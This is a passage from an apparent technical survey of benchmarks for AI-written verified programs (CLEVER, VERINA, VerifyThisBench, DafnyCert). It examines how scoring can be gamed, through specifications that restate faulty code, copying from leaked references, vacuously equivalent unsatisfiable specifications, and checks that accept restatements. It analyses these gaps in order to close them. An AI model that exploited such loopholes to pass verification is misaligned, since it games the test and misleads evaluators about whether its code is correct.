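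A judge with broader instructions might have caught this. *Maestro* (2026), a multi-agent system for developing Lean proofs, has a model compare each program with the formal specification and an informal description of the requested algorithm. That judge must reject a correct algorithm with the wrong running time and rank efficiency above ease of proof. AlgoVeri's judge also checks for the requested algorithm. But giving a judge more to assess makes the score depend more on a model's judgment, in addition to the proof.

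*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) avoids that dependence by placing no such restriction on the program. In its Dafny tasks, the specification uses ordinary functions that a submission may call, and the acceptance test does not prescribe how the program should work. Dafny verifies the submission against its contract, and the evaluator then compiles it to Java and runs it on a fixed test. This is reasonable for measuring whether a model can deliver software that meets its contract, since programmers often reuse existing functions. But if a postcondition sets the result equal to one of those functions applied to the inputs, as in the farm task, a submission can get full marks by calling that function once.

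## Hiding the reference specification and proving against it

Declarative references, ghost code and rules about loops only help when the benchmark supplies the specification. If the model writes the specification too, it can describe whatever its code happens to do. CLEVER and VERINA therefore withhold a reference specification and compare the model's version with it. CLEVER requires a proof that the two are equivalent, while VERINA falls back on tests when no proof is available. Both also require the model's code to satisfy the reference, so a proof that the code satisfies the model's own specification earns no credit.

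### CLEVER's two stages

A model taking the full CLEVER test receives a description in words and has to produce four things:

1. a specification, without seeing the reference
2. a proof that this specification is equivalent to the reference
3. a program
4. a proof that the program satisfies the reference

Thakur and colleagues call steps 1 and 2 specification certification, and steps 3 and 4 implementation certification. The model solves a problem only if Lean accepts both proofs.

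Step 2 is the isomorphism proof. For a program with one input, the model has to prove this theorem, where `problem_spec` is the reference and `generated_spec` is the model's version:

```lean
theorem spec_isomorphism :
    ∀ impl, (∀ x, problem_spec impl x) ↔ (∀ x, generated_spec impl x)
```

The theorem covers every possible program, not only the one the model will write. It holds if each program satisfies the reference on all inputs exactly when it satisfies the generated specification on all inputs.

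The faulty `largest` discussed earlier starts its running maximum at zero, and the restated specification repeats that error. For the list −3, −7, the reference specification requires −3, but the restated one requires 0. A correct program therefore satisfies the reference but not the restatement, so the theorem is false and cannot be proved.

The reference stays hidden only during step 1. A model needs both specifications to prove them equivalent, so the prompt for step 2 includes the reference. By then the model can't use it to revise its specification, because the procedure doesn't return to step 1.

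### Problem 53 from start to finish

Problem 53 asks for the sum of two integers. It is the only problem that any system solved end to end in Thakur and colleagues' own tests, and they print all five of its parts. Three of them are definitions:

```lean
-- the reference
def problem_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  let spec (res : Int) := res - x - y = 0
  ∃ result, impl x y = result ∧ spec result

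-- the model's specification
def generated_spec (impl : Int → Int → Int) (x y : Int) : Prop :=
  impl x y = x + y

-- the model's program
def implementation (x y : Int) : Int := x + y
```

The reference disguises the addition as a subtraction. The model wrote the addition openly, once in its specification and once in its program.

The fourth part, the isomorphism proof, has two halves. The first assumes that a program satisfies the reference, so its output minus x minus y is zero. Lean's linear arithmetic tactic, `linarith`, rearranges this into the model's equation. The second assumes that the output is x + y, and `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, confirms that x + y − x − y is zero.

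The last part, the correctness proof, consists of five commands that unfold the definitions and simplify. GPT-4o used the same five commands to prove its copied program correct for the leaking version of problem 72. The disguise in the reference therefore added no steps to this proof, although it did make the isomorphism proof necessary.

The accepted specification looks like a restatement of the program, since it sets the output equal to the program's expression. In CLEVER the model writes the specification first, so the program repeats the specification, but the pair would look the same if the order were reversed. Hiding the reference stops a restatement of wrong code from earning credit, but still allows restatement.

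Restating the code doesn't save the model any work either. Given the isomorphism theorem, the program's correctness follows in one line:

```lean
example (iso : ∀ impl, (∀ x y, problem_spec impl x y) ↔
                       (∀ x y, generated_spec impl x y)) :
    ∀ x y, problem_spec implementation x y :=
  (iso implementation).mpr (fun _ _ => rfl)
```

The `rfl` proves that the program satisfies a specification that restates it, and the isomorphism shows that the program also satisfies the reference. So whenever a specification just sets the output equal to some code, proving it equivalent to the reference also proves the code correct. The model therefore does the verification in step 2 instead of step 4.

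A specification that restates the code allows exactly one output for each input, so it is equivalent to the reference only if the reference also allows just one. If a task has several right answers and the reference accepts them all, a model that restates correct code will fail step 2.

### Which specification the model sees when it writes code

Hiding the reference in step 1 does not stop the model from copying code out of it if the model sees it in step 3. Thakur and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about whether it does. The pseudocode passes the description and the model's own specification to step 3, but the prompts in the appendix instead contain `problem_spec`, the reference. In the paper's worked example, about absolute values, the model receives the reference's disguised equations, not the plain case distinction in the generated specification.

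The published scores show that the experiments did not follow the pseudocode exactly. In the pseudocode, the test ends if step 2 fails, so no system could certify more programs than specifications. But Claude 3.7, with a proof-search agent called COPRA, certified 14 programs and only two specifications, so the team must have run step 3 on problems where the model had no certified specification.

The models tested on CLEVER almost certainly saw the reference specification when they wrote their programs. Sosso and colleagues audited the benchmark using its own testing code. They had agents write programs from the reference, and they describe this as CLEVER's protocol. They add that the testing code has no built-in way to check a program against a generated specification. Ye and colleagues also classify CLEVER's code stage as writing code from a given reference. In their announcement on the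 Lean community's forum, Thakur and colleagues say that the model writes its program "given the verified specification", which could mean either the reference or the generated specification.

In that case, only the non-computable style protects step 3, and that style has gaps. For example, the reference for problem 48 calls a one-line executable palindrome check. A model can't copy that line into its specification in step 1, but it can paste it into its program in step 3.

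CLEVER could close this gap by showing the reference only after the model has submitted its program. The model would then have to write code from the description alone, and it might guess wrongly about a case that the description leaves open.

### How VERINA scores a generated specification

Ye and colleagues replace the single equivalence with separate conditions for the precondition and the postcondition. A generated specification is sound if it allows only programs that the reference allows, and complete if it allows all of them. In the table, P and Q are the reference's precondition and postcondition, P′ and Q′ are the model's, x stands for the inputs and y for the output. Each formula must hold for all x and y.

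| | Sound if | Complete if |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | P(x) → P′(x) | P′(x) → P(x) |
| Postcondition | P(x) ∧ Q′(x, y) → Q(x, y) | P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) → Q′(x, y) |

When a precondition allows more inputs, fewer programs pass, because a program must give a right answer for every allowed input. A sound precondition must therefore allow at least every input that the reference allows.

Ye and colleagues illustrate this with removeElement, where the reference requires the position k to be less than the array's size. If a model writes k < size − 1, its precondition is unsound because it excludes position 4 of a five-element array, which is valid. If it writes k < size + 1, its precondition is incomplete because it allows position 5, which doesn't exist.

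The postcondition that restates the faulty `largest` is neither sound nor complete. For the list −3, −7, it accepts 0, which the reference rejects, and rejects −3, which the reference accepts. A postcondition that requires only that the result occur in the list is complete but unsound. CLEVER would reject both postconditions without distinguishing them, whereas VERINA's scores show what kind of mistake the model made.

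To check a formula, Ye and colleagues first ask a language model to prove it in Lean. If the model fails, they test the formula on the task's examples, typically five correct input-output pairs and 12 incorrect ones. A postcondition must accept the correct outputs to be complete and reject the incorrect ones to be sound. Lean can often decide each case by computation. When it can't, for instance because a quantifier ranges over infinitely many numbers, a tool called `plausible` searches up to 1,000 random values for counterexamples.

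The evaluator can therefore return several verdicts. A proof shows that the formula holds, and a counterexample shows that it doesn't. If the specification only passes the tests, the verdict is that the formula might hold. Some cases remain unknown, and Ye and colleagues report them as error bars.

In practice, tests account for nearly all the specifications judged correct. 51.0% of the specifications that o4-mini wrote passed tests for soundness and completeness, but the provers could confirm at most 3.7%. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the figures were 41.6% and 3.7%. Ye and colleagues inspected 20 randomly chosen specifications that had passed the tests without a proof and found that the tests were right every time, though a sample this small is still compatible with an error rate of more than 10%.

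Tests are a weaker defence against restatement than a proof. Suppose every list in the test suite for `largest` contained a positive number. The faulty program would return the right answer on all of them, so the specification that restates it would accept every correct output in the suite and reject every incorrect one. Only a list of negative numbers reveals the error. Ye and colleagues made sure that their tests run every line of the reference program, but `largest` has only one line, which any list will run.

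CLEVER would reject this specification whatever the test results. But it also rejects good specifications when the model can't find the isomorphism proof. If VERINA had required proofs, more than 90% of the specifications that passed its tests would have failed.

Ye and colleagues criticise CLEVER for needing a reference specification, because a developer who already has a correct specification has no reason to generate another. The same objection applies to VERINA, whose formulas contain P and Q and whose tests were checked against them. Both benchmarks use problems with known specifications to measure a skill that matters mostly when no one has written a specification.

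### VERINA's rule about what to prove

In VERINA's end-to-end task, the model writes a program and a specification from the description, each independently of the other. It then has to prove that its program satisfies the reference specification rather than its own. Ye and colleagues introduced this rule to stop a model from writing code and a specification that are equal by definition, which would make the proof trivial.

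Without the rule, the faulty `largest` and its restatement would pass the proof step. The rule prevents this by requiring a proof that the program satisfies the reference, and no such proof exists because the program violates it. The generated specification is not used in the proof and affects only its own soundness and completeness scores.

As in CLEVER, a model can get full marks for a specification that restates correct code. A postcondition that sets the result equal to a correct program's output is sound, and it is complete if the reference allows no other output. The rule prevents restatement from helping with the proof but does not penalise specifications written this way.

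This arrangement also protects against leaks in VERINA's own reference specifications. The postcondition of CountLessThan, for example, gives away the fold that solves the task. In the end-to-end task, the model reads that postcondition only after writing its program, so it can't copy the fold. The leak may still shorten the proof if the model happened to write the same fold.

Ye and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best model, o3, produced both a correct program and a correct specification in 41.2% of attempts. When they also required the proof, the best score fell to 3.2%, shared by o3 and o4-mini. These models had one attempt at each proof and no feedback from Lean.

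### CLEVER's scores, from 1 to 59 of 161

Thakur and colleagues' 2025 results were lower still. They tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1, then ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 again with COPRA searching for the proofs. Each system had 600 seconds per problem. Five of the six systems solved only problem 53, and GPT-4o without COPRA solved nothing.

Certifying specifications was the harder half of the task. No system certified more than three, although at least 71% of each system's generated specifications compiled. The successful isomorphism proofs averaged 16 to 38 lines, depending on the system, compared with 6 to 14 for the correctness proofs.

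In 2026 Sosso and colleagues repeated all four steps with agents that could run Lean, read its error messages and search its library. They tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and Kimi K2.5 in OpenHands. A fresh agent handled each step, so the agent that attempted the isomorphism proof had not written the specification. Each agent had one attempt, limited to one hour for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and four hours for Kimi K2.5, which ran more slowly.

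Agents that couldn't finish a proof had to explain why, either by reporting a failure or by arguing that the task was impossible. In step 2, an agent arguing impossibility also had to decide whether one of the specifications contradicted the description or both were defensible readings of it. Sosso and colleagues could therefore count both accepted specifications, which the agent proved equivalent to the reference as CLEVER requires, and valid specifications, which the agent judged to be fair readings of the description whether or not they matched the reference.

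The agents attempted the benchmark once with a simple prompt and once with added guidance on writing specifications. The table gives the number of problems, out of 161, on which each system succeeded. For specifications, a problem counts if the system succeeded with either prompt.

| System | Valid specification | Accepted specification | Program proved against reference | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
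| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 158 | 62 | 104 | 55 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 | 150 | 60 | 105 | 56 |
| OpenHands, Kimi K2.5 | 140 | 46 | 77 | 35 |

Claude's end-to-end total rose to 59 with a third prompt, which called for several alternative specifications. The rise from 1 to 59 reflects newer models, better tools and six times as much time per step as the 2025 systems had for a whole problem, so it doesn't measure progress in models alone.

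The agents may also have seen CLEVER's references in training, because these have been public since February 2025. Hiding them from the prompt doesn't prevent this. Sosso and colleagues argue that a model that remembered the references would have reproduced them, but most of the generated specifications differed. They also ran GPT-5.1, whose training data ends before CLEVER's release, on 16 problems. It flagged seven of the nine faulty references and none of the other seven. This supports the audit's findings about errors, but it doesn't show how much exposure raised the scores. GPT-5.1 completed fewer proofs than GPT-5.4, but a weaker model would do so even if exposure had no effect.

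Sosso and colleagues also had agents prove their programs against their own specifications instead of the hidden reference. Claude succeeded on 154 problems, GPT-5.4 on 155 and Kimi on 140. These proofs sometimes exposed mistakes in a generated specification that the comparison with the reference had missed, such as a mishandled borderline case. They would not have exposed a specification that restates the program, since the program satisfies it by construction. The agents judged few of the specifications to be wrong, though. Claude's total fell from 154 to 151 counting only valid specifications, and to 60 counting only accepted ones. Much of the drop to 60 comes from faults in the references.

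### Eighty faulty references

When the agents' specifications didn't match the reference, the reference was usually at fault. In Claude's run with the simple prompt, 59 specifications were accepted. Of the rest, Claude attributed 66 mismatches to the reference alone and nine to its own specification alone. It considered both readings defensible in 22 cases, and the remaining five were timeouts or cases where it found errors in both specifications.

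Sosso and colleagues combined Claude's runs into one verdict for each problem. They judged 80 references faulty, and found that problem 160 has a faulty helper function as well as the errors in its printed specification. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose reports were not used in these verdicts, between them identified the reference as faulty in 77 of the 81 problems. The CLEVER team then reviewed and accepted every finding, and is correcting the benchmark for its next release.

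This makes false alarms unlikely, but the audit may have missed some faults. If an agent misreads a description the same way the reference's writer did, the two specifications match and nobody notices. On problems 95 and 97, GPT-5.4 repeated the reference's mistake and proved the two specifications equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found these errors only because other runs had disagreed with the reference.

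A faulty reference affects steps 2 and 3 differently. Problem 89 asks for a function that encrypts text by shifting letters, but the reference shifts them in the wrong direction. An agent that correctly specifies encryption can't prove its specification equivalent to one for decryption, so it fails step 2. In step 3, an agent that sees the reference can write the program it describes. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the 81 faulty entries, GPT-5.4 against 33 and Kimi against 24.

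The faults that survive step 4 tend to make the reference too weak. Claude proved programs against 13 of the 17 entries with this kind of fault but only 21 of the other 64. Writing specifications without seeing the reference therefore turned out to be a good way to check the reference. Claude reported only 44 of the faulty entries while proving programs.

The audit does not establish whether CLEVER's non-computable style caused these errors, because nobody has written the same problems in a computable style to see whether fewer would occur. The most common encoding mistakes were input conditions written as requirements (15 problems) and missing parentheses (12).

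In the team's preliminary study, provers found errors in 17 of 49 CLEVER entries and in six of VERINA's 189. Six is probably too low, since Harmonic's prover disproved 23 VERINA tasks, but even 23 would be a much smaller share than CLEVER's. The difference is suggestive, but it may have little to do with style, because VERINA's specifications were tested on correct and incorrect outputs before release, and some of the errors in both benchmarks were in the programs rather than the specifications.

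### Good specifications that don't match

Correcting the 80 references would not close the gap between valid and accepted specifications. On the 80 problems whose references and helpers the audit found sound, Claude wrote a valid specification for 77 but an accepted one for only 61. Some of the difference comes from proofs the agents couldn't finish, and much of it comes from ambiguous descriptions.

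In 13 problems, Claude never matched a sound reference because it settled a question the task left open differently. One task is to find the positive numbers in a list. The reference accepts them in any order, but Claude required the original order. Other disagreements concern how to handle a very short list or a triangle with sides of length zero. About half of the differences that Sosso and colleagues classified concern such cases at the edge of the permitted inputs.

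A specification that restates code will often fail in the same way. A program that filters a list keeps the original order, so a specification that restates it requires that order and rejects other arrangements that the reference allows. The agents here had no code to restate when they wrote their specifications, so their stricter readings are not evidence of restatement. Their specifications were also not always stricter. Of the 22 simple-prompt specifications from Claude that differed defensibly from the reference, 15 were stronger and one was weaker, but for GPT-5.4, four were stronger and 12 were weaker.

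Problem 32 is to find a root of a polynomial, and every agent required an exact one. The reference accepts an approximate root, within a tolerance that is not in the description. The agents' reading is natural but impossible to satisfy, because the program must return a fraction and the only real root of x³ + 2 is not a fraction.

Guidance on how to write specifications didn't help Claude match the reference. With the guided prompt, the number of valid specifications rose from 147 to 157, but the number accepted fell from 59 to 56. When asked for several readings, Claude wrote 290 candidates for 105 problems, and only 15, covering 11 problems, were equivalent to the reference.

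These results suggest that Claude already writes good specifications and that CLEVER's test partly measures whether it guesses the author's choices. Some caution is needed because agents running the same model both wrote the specifications and judged them valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's verdicts and found them sound. CLEVER's developers checked the faulty references, but nobody outside Sosso's team has checked the specifications judged valid.

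Sosso and colleagues recommend resolving the ambiguities before the test begins, either by writing more precise descriptions or by having a model search for alternative readings until none remain. In a benchmark that hides its reference, however, a more precise description leaves the tested model less to work out, and one that lists the cases in order may give away the program in words.

### Equivalence between impossible specifications

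The isomorphism theorem can also accept wrong specifications, because it compares the two specifications only through programs that satisfy them on all inputs. If no program can satisfy either the reference or the generated specification, both sides of the double arrow are false for every program, and the theorem is true whatever else the specifications contain.

The reference for problem 49, the remainder of 2ⁿ divided by p, is impossible to satisfy when p is zero, because it lists 0 < p as a requirement. A model could therefore submit this:

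```lean
def generated_spec (impl : Nat → Nat → Nat) (n p : Nat) : Prop :=
  0 < p ∧ impl n p = 7
```

This specification requires the answer 7 for every input, which has nothing to do with remainders. It is also impossible to satisfy when p is zero, so it is equivalent to the reference in CLEVER's sense, and the proof only has to cover that one value of p.

Sosso and colleagues found two cases of such vacuous equivalence, both from Claude's attempt to write several specifications per problem. They were on problem 67, whose reference specification cannot be satisfied on malformed input, and on problem 160, where the faulty helper gives no result for a division by zero.

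These cases can raise a model's specification score but not its end-to-end score, because solving a problem end to end also requires proving a program correct against the reference, and no program can satisfy an impossible reference. All 59 of Claude's end-to-end successes are on problems rated sound in the audit.

Sosso and colleagues propose two repairs. One is to compare the specifications input by input:

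```lean
∀ impl x, problem_spec impl x ↔ generated_spec impl x
```

This would catch the specification that requires 7, since the two differ when p is 5. But it would also reject some correct specifications. CLEVER's reference for the absolute value relates the program's output at x to its output at −x. A program that returns 3 for the input 3 and 7 for the input −3 satisfies the plain specification at the input 3, because that specification depends only on the output there, but it does not satisfy the reference. Both specifications accept the same programs when checked on all inputs, but they give different results for this program at the input 3. The same would happen with any reference that mentions the program's outputs at other inputs, such as the one for the sum of the numbers from 1 to n.

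The other repair is to require a witness, a program proved to satisfy each specification. This works for references of every form, and one witness is enough because a program that satisfies one of two provably equivalent specifications also satisfies the other. It takes more effort, since CLEVER released complete correctness proofs for only four problems. New benchmarks can avoid the difficulty by writing postconditions about an output value instead of a whole program, as VERINA does. Specifications can then be compared input by input without rejecting correct ones, and an impossible case at one input can't hide a disagreement at another.

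## Asking for the specification first, and how often models restate their code

CLEVER and VERINA both rely on a hidden reference specification. Without one, a benchmark can still control what the model has seen when it writes its own specification. Existing benchmarks use four arrangements: the model writes the specification before the code, writes the two separately, writes both in one answer, or derives the specification from existing code. Nobody seems to have compared how often models restate their code in the specification under each arrangement, and most published figures measure a different fault.

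### Specification before code

In CLEVER, the model writes the specification before the program. It gets only the description and the function's signature, so it has no program to copy. But it can still plan how its program will work and write that plan as the specification.

CLEVER's own prompt contains an example of this. Thakur and colleagues include a sample task, finding the absolute value of an integer, and give the model this specification as the sample answer:

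```lean
∃ result, impl x = result ∧
  (x ≥ 0 → result = x) ∧
  (x < 0 → result = -x)
```

The two implications are the branches of an if-then-else. In the sample for the proof-search agent COPRA, the same specification appears as `impl x = if x < 0 then -x else x`, where the right-hand side is executable. A model that has written this line can reuse the right-hand side as its program and prove with `rfl` that the two match.

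The task also has a specification without branches:

```lean
result ≥ 0 ∧ (result = x ∨ result = -x)
```

This allows exactly one result for every x, but the solver has to work out which of the two candidates is not negative. Thakur and colleagues' reference for this task also treats the two signs of x separately, but it obscures the results by writing them as equations, whereas the sample answer states them directly. The prompt excerpts they print include no advice against describing a method.

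For such a small function the branches do little harm, since many textbooks define the absolute value this way. A specification based on the model's plan does harm when the plan is wrong. A model that plans to find the largest number in a list by starting from zero can write `r = xs.foldl max 0` as its postcondition before it has written any code, and its program will then satisfy it. Asking for the specification first stops the model from copying a finished program, but the model can still make the same mistake in both the specification and the program.

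One possible remedy is to advise the model on style. In their audit of CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues used a guided prompt that recommended relational formulations, which describe how the output relates to the input instead of computing it. No one seems to have counted how often the agents followed this advice.

### Code and specification written separately

In VERINA's end-to-end task, the model writes the code and the specification independently, so it can't copy one from the other. It can still use the same algorithm in both, or misread the description the same way both times.

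The scores give a rough idea of how closely the correctness of a model's program and specification are linked. In Ye and colleagues' tests, o3 wrote a correct program in 72.6% of attempts and a correct specification in 52.3%. If the two were unrelated, both would be correct in about 38% of attempts, but both were correct in 41.2%. The small excess may only mean that tasks that are easy to program are also easy to specify.

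These scores provide little evidence about shared mistakes, because most of o3's failed programs did not compile. Only 1.6% of its attempts compiled and then failed a test, and this share was no higher than 4.5% for any of the ten models. A program that doesn't compile can't satisfy any specification, so models tested on VERINA have few opportunities to restate a program that compiles but is wrong.

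### Everything in one answer

VerifyThisBench requires models to write the specification, code and proof together. In a Dafny file the postcondition appears above the body, but that order doesn't show which the model worked out first. The model may have chosen an algorithm before writing either.

Three features of the benchmark give the model something to restate. Many of the task descriptions include pseudocode, which the model can turn into a postcondition as easily as into a program. The model also gets four more attempts after the first, and each time it sees the verifier's error messages and all its earlier attempts. If the code doesn't meet the postcondition, the model can change either one, and changing the postcondition may be less work.

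The third feature is the sequence of tasks. Deng and colleagues took the tasks from a verification competition whose challenges often have several parts, and the model carries its final attempt at one part over to the next. Some parts require an implementation and others require a proof about one. If the implementation comes first, the model can see its own code when it writes the specification.

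VerifyThisBench accepts specifications that restate the code. The extra attempts raised o3-mini's pass rate from 3.6% to 9.4%, and some of that gain may come from models changing their specifications to match the code more closely. Comparing each model's first and last specifications would show how often this happened. This would be manageable, since the published rates amount to 617 passing solutions across nine models and seven tools. Of these, 251 are in CBMC, which checks C programs for violated assertions and so finds little if the model writes weak ones.

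Ye and colleagues note that two earlier Dafny benchmarks, Dafny-Synthesis and Clover, also combine the specification and the proof in a single task.

### Specification from existing code

A model has the most to copy when it starts from a finished program. Sosso and colleagues describe VeriBench, a 2026 benchmark, as having the model translate Python reference programs into Lean. A restatement there would be the Python program rewritten as a Lean postcondition. If the Python is correct, so is the restatement, but a proof against it adds little because it shows only that two translations of the same program agree.

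VERINA also has a task called specification inference, in which the model receives the description and a program, writes a specification, and proves that the program satisfies it. Because the model writes the specification, it can make the proof trivial with a postcondition that sets the result equal to the program's output. Comparing the specification with VERINA's reference can still expose a restatement of a wrong program, but a restatement of a correct program can get full marks, as in the end-to-end task.

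VerifyThisBenchXS, an easier version of Deng and colleagues' benchmark, has 196 tasks in which the model fills in missing specifications. The model sees human-written code with its proof annotations, which are a better source for the specification than the code is. For example, it can turn the loop invariant for `largest` into the right postcondition by replacing "every element visited so far" with "every element". But the pass criterion is the same as in the full benchmark, so a restatement of the code would also pass, and in many cases an empty postcondition would too.

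### What models did with the reference code in view

Ye and colleagues came closest to testing copying directly. They had models write VERINA specifications with no code, with the reference code in the prompt, and with code written by a model. The table shows the percentage of specifications that were both sound and complete.

| Model | No code | Reference code | Model-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
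| o4-mini | 51.0 | 50.6 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.6 | 43.9 | 41.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 43.3 | 45.8 |

The reference code made almost no difference. Ye and colleagues add that a model could have used the code directly in its specification, but report that they found no sign of this when they inspected the results by hand. They don't say how many specifications they read or what they would have counted as copying.

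The flat scores are better evidence than the inspection. VERINA's reference programs pass all its tests, so a postcondition that sets the result equal to the program's output would accept every correct output in the tests and reject every altered one. A model that copied every program would therefore lose marks mainly on its preconditions. For o4-mini, 91.0% of preconditions were sound and 82.1% were complete, so copying every program should have raised its overall score far above 51%. The score didn't rise, so o4-mini can't have copied often, unless it did so mainly on tasks it would have got right anyway.

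Ye and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of copying. Programmers rarely use code as a specification, and the prompts directed models towards constraining the program's behaviour rather than replicating its details. The printed prompt does this only indirectly, by asking for a specification that "constrains the program implementation" and a postcondition based on the task description. It doesn't forbid copying. Each prompt also contained two worked examples, which probably influenced the style of the answers. A different prompt might therefore give a different result, as might training that rewards accepted proofs, since these models gained nothing from an easier proof.

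A further experiment replaced the code with a natural-language summary of its behaviour. With a summary of the reference code, o4-mini scored 53.2%, slightly more than with the code itself, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell to 37.3%. If seeing the code had led models to copy it, removing it should have had a more consistent effect. But models wrote the summaries, and Ye and colleagues suspect that some contained confusing detail.

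### Restating, weak and wrong specifications

The other published counts are easier to interpret if we separate three faults, and a program that o4-mini wrote for VERINA helps distinguish them. The task gives the program two lists. For each number in the first list, it must find that number in the second and return the first larger number after it, or −1 if there is none. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1, 4], the correct output is [4, 4, 4].

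The program searches the second list for the number and then looks for a larger one. But if the very next element is not larger, the program forgets that it has found the number and starts searching for it again. It therefore returns 4, −1, −1. A specification for this task can treat the two outputs in four ways:

| Accepts 4, 4, 4 | Accepts 4, −1, −1 | Verdict on this input |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | correct |
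| yes | yes | weak |
| no | yes | agrees with the faulty program |
| no | no | wrong in some other way |

A specification that restates the program falls in the third row. A model that misread the task could occasionally write a specification that falls there too, but a misreading is unlikely to reproduce such an odd error.

If the program is correct, its output is the right output and this comparison can't detect a restatement. Only the form of the specification can, and even an equation for the result isn't proof of copying. In another VERINA task, the program must remove every occurrence of a given number from a list. The reference program does this with a recursive function, while the reference postcondition is:

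```lean
result = lst.filter (fun x => x ≠ target)
```

This specification leaks, but it doesn't restate the reference program. Proving that the recursive function and the filter agree requires induction, and o4-mini found the proof only on its 24th attempt. The proof checks one description of the task against another, which it wouldn't do if the specification restated the program.

### A score that accepts restatements

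VeriEquivBench, a Dafny benchmark built from LeetCode programming puzzles, automatically checks generated specifications without a reference. It tests whether the specification allows, for each input, only the output of the accompanying code. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes this check and improves on it.

The check accepts restatements, including restatements of faulty code. Here it is in simplified form, applied to a program that looks for the largest number but starts from zero:

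```dafny
function MaxFrom(s: seq<int>, m: int): int {
  if |s| == 0 then m
  else MaxFrom(s[1..], if s[0] > m then s[0] else m)
}

method Largest(s: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |s| > 0
  ensures r == MaxFrom(s, 0)
{ r := MaxFrom(s, 0); }

method Check(s: seq<int>)
  requires |s| > 0
{
  var r: int := *;               // any value at all
  assume r == MaxFrom(s, 0);     // that meets the postcondition
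  var v := Largest(s);
  assert r == v;                 // must equal the program's output
}
```

Dafny can use only what the postcondition guarantees about `v`, which is that it equals `MaxFrom(s, 0)`. The check assumes that `r` also equals `MaxFrom(s, 0)`, so the last line follows immediately. The specification passes even though it requires the answer 0 for the list −3, −7.

The check rejects weak specifications. If the postcondition required only that the result occur in the list, `r` and `v` could be different elements and the assertion would fail. A correct program with the full declarative postcondition passes because both values occur in the list and neither can exceed the other, so they are equal.

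For tasks with several right answers, the check can reject a good specification and accept one that restates the code. Suppose the task is to return the positive numbers of a list in any order. A specification that allows any order fails because it permits more than one output, while one that repeats the code passes because the code always returns the same order. Using this check as a training reward would encourage restatement on such tasks, unless a second check compared the specification with the description.

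Silva and colleagues' own tool, DafnyCert, calls the program twice on the same input and has Dafny prove from the postcondition alone that the results agree. This version works on more programs but accepts restatements for the same reason. They call a specification strong if it allows exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. They note that a strong specification may still describe the wrong behaviour.

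### What the published counts measure

DafnyCert backs each verdict with evidence that anyone can recheck. To show that a specification is weak, it finds a second program that also satisfies the specification, and an input on which the two programs give different outputs. Silva and colleagues applied it to 3,910 verified methods from VeriEquivBench and Dafny-Synthesis and completed the 340 cases that the tool could not settle automatically. They found 3,323 weak specifications and 587 strong ones.

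They did not count restatements, but their results set an upper limit on how many there could be. A specification that fully restates a program allows only that program's output, so it is always strong. In VeriEquivBench, 420 of 3,692 specifications are strong, so at most 11.4% can be full restatements. In Dafny-Synthesis the limit is 167 of 218, or 76.6%, which is too high to be informative. These limits don't cover specifications that restate only part of the code, since those may be weak.

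VeriEquivBench also contains specifications that a language model wrote before and after seeing a Python solution. The model first wrote a specification directly from each description. It then received that specification, the description and a Python solution, and wrote verified Dafny code with a specification of its own. Among files with a single method, 107 of the 359 specifications from the first step are strong (29.8%), compared with 88 of the 1,175 from the second (7.5%). At most 7.5% of these second-step specifications therefore fully restate the code.

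This comparison doesn't show that seeing code discourages restatement. The benchmark labels the second set "weak", and its prompts may have asked for weak specifications. The model also had to make the code verify in the second step, which is easier if the specification requires little. Silva and colleagues excluded methods that Dafny could not verify, which may have removed more of the demanding specifications. Two of them read ten of the 88 strong specifications and found that all ten matched the task, but they weren't checking whether any repeated the code.

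The models mostly left requirements out. One VeriEquivBench task asks how many rungs a person must add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also verifies. In about 296 of 491 randomly sampled methods, DafnyCert could replace the whole body with default values and still satisfy the specification, even though the output differed from the original's on at least one input.

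The table sets these figures beside others that might be mistaken for a rate of restatement.

| Source | Specifications | Model and prompt | Fault counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | VERINA, number inspected not given | several models, with reference code in the prompt | copied code, by manual inspection | none found |
| Ye and colleagues | VERINA, 189 tasks, five attempts each | ten models, asked for a sound and complete postcondition | rejects a correct output in the tests | 0 to 3.6%, depending on the model |
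| Silva and colleagues | VeriEquivBench, 3,692 methods | a language model, in the two steps described above | allows more than one output | 3,272 |
| Silva and colleagues | Dafny-Synthesis, 218 methods | GPT-4 and PaLM-2, several prompts | allows more than one output | 51 |
| Sosso and colleagues | CLEVER, 161 problems per prompt | Claude Opus 4.6, simple and guided prompts | contradicts the description or tests, as judged by the same model | 10 with the simple prompt, 2 with the guided one |

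Only the first row concerns restatement, and it has no sample size. None of these benchmarks measures how often models restate their code.

The second row does limit how common restatements of faulty programs can be, provided the tests include an input on which the program gives a wrong output. A postcondition that restates the program rejects the correct output for that input, so it is among the at most 3.6% of postconditions that rejected a correct output. This is consistent with the small number of VERINA programs that compiled but failed a test. Restatements of correct programs could be much more common without changing any figure in the table.

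One specification in the Dafny-Synthesis results could restate a bug in the code. It allows exactly one output for each input but describes behaviour that doesn't match the task. Silva and colleagues confirmed this by reading the specification, though they don't say whether it repeats the code.

Some other counts concern specifications that people wrote. Sosso and colleagues mention that automatic tests in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* flagged 18 CLEVER reference specifications as defective, 16 of them because the postcondition was too weak. These are faults in the benchmark, so they are not evidence of how models write specifications.

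Existing files could give a first estimate of how often models restate their code. Sosso and colleagues ran three systems on 161 problems with two prompts, producing up to 966 specifications written before any code. To keep CLEVER out of training data, they published only cryptographic fingerprints of these files, but they offer the full records on request. Someone could count how many specifications set the result equal to an executable expression, and how many of the later programs use the same expression.

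### An experiment that would measure restatement

Comparing the four orders would take a new experiment, but a small one. VERINA's 189 tasks would suit it because they come with descriptions, reference programs and tests. The same model would write a specification for each task under five conditions:

1. before writing its own program
2. in a separate conversation from the program
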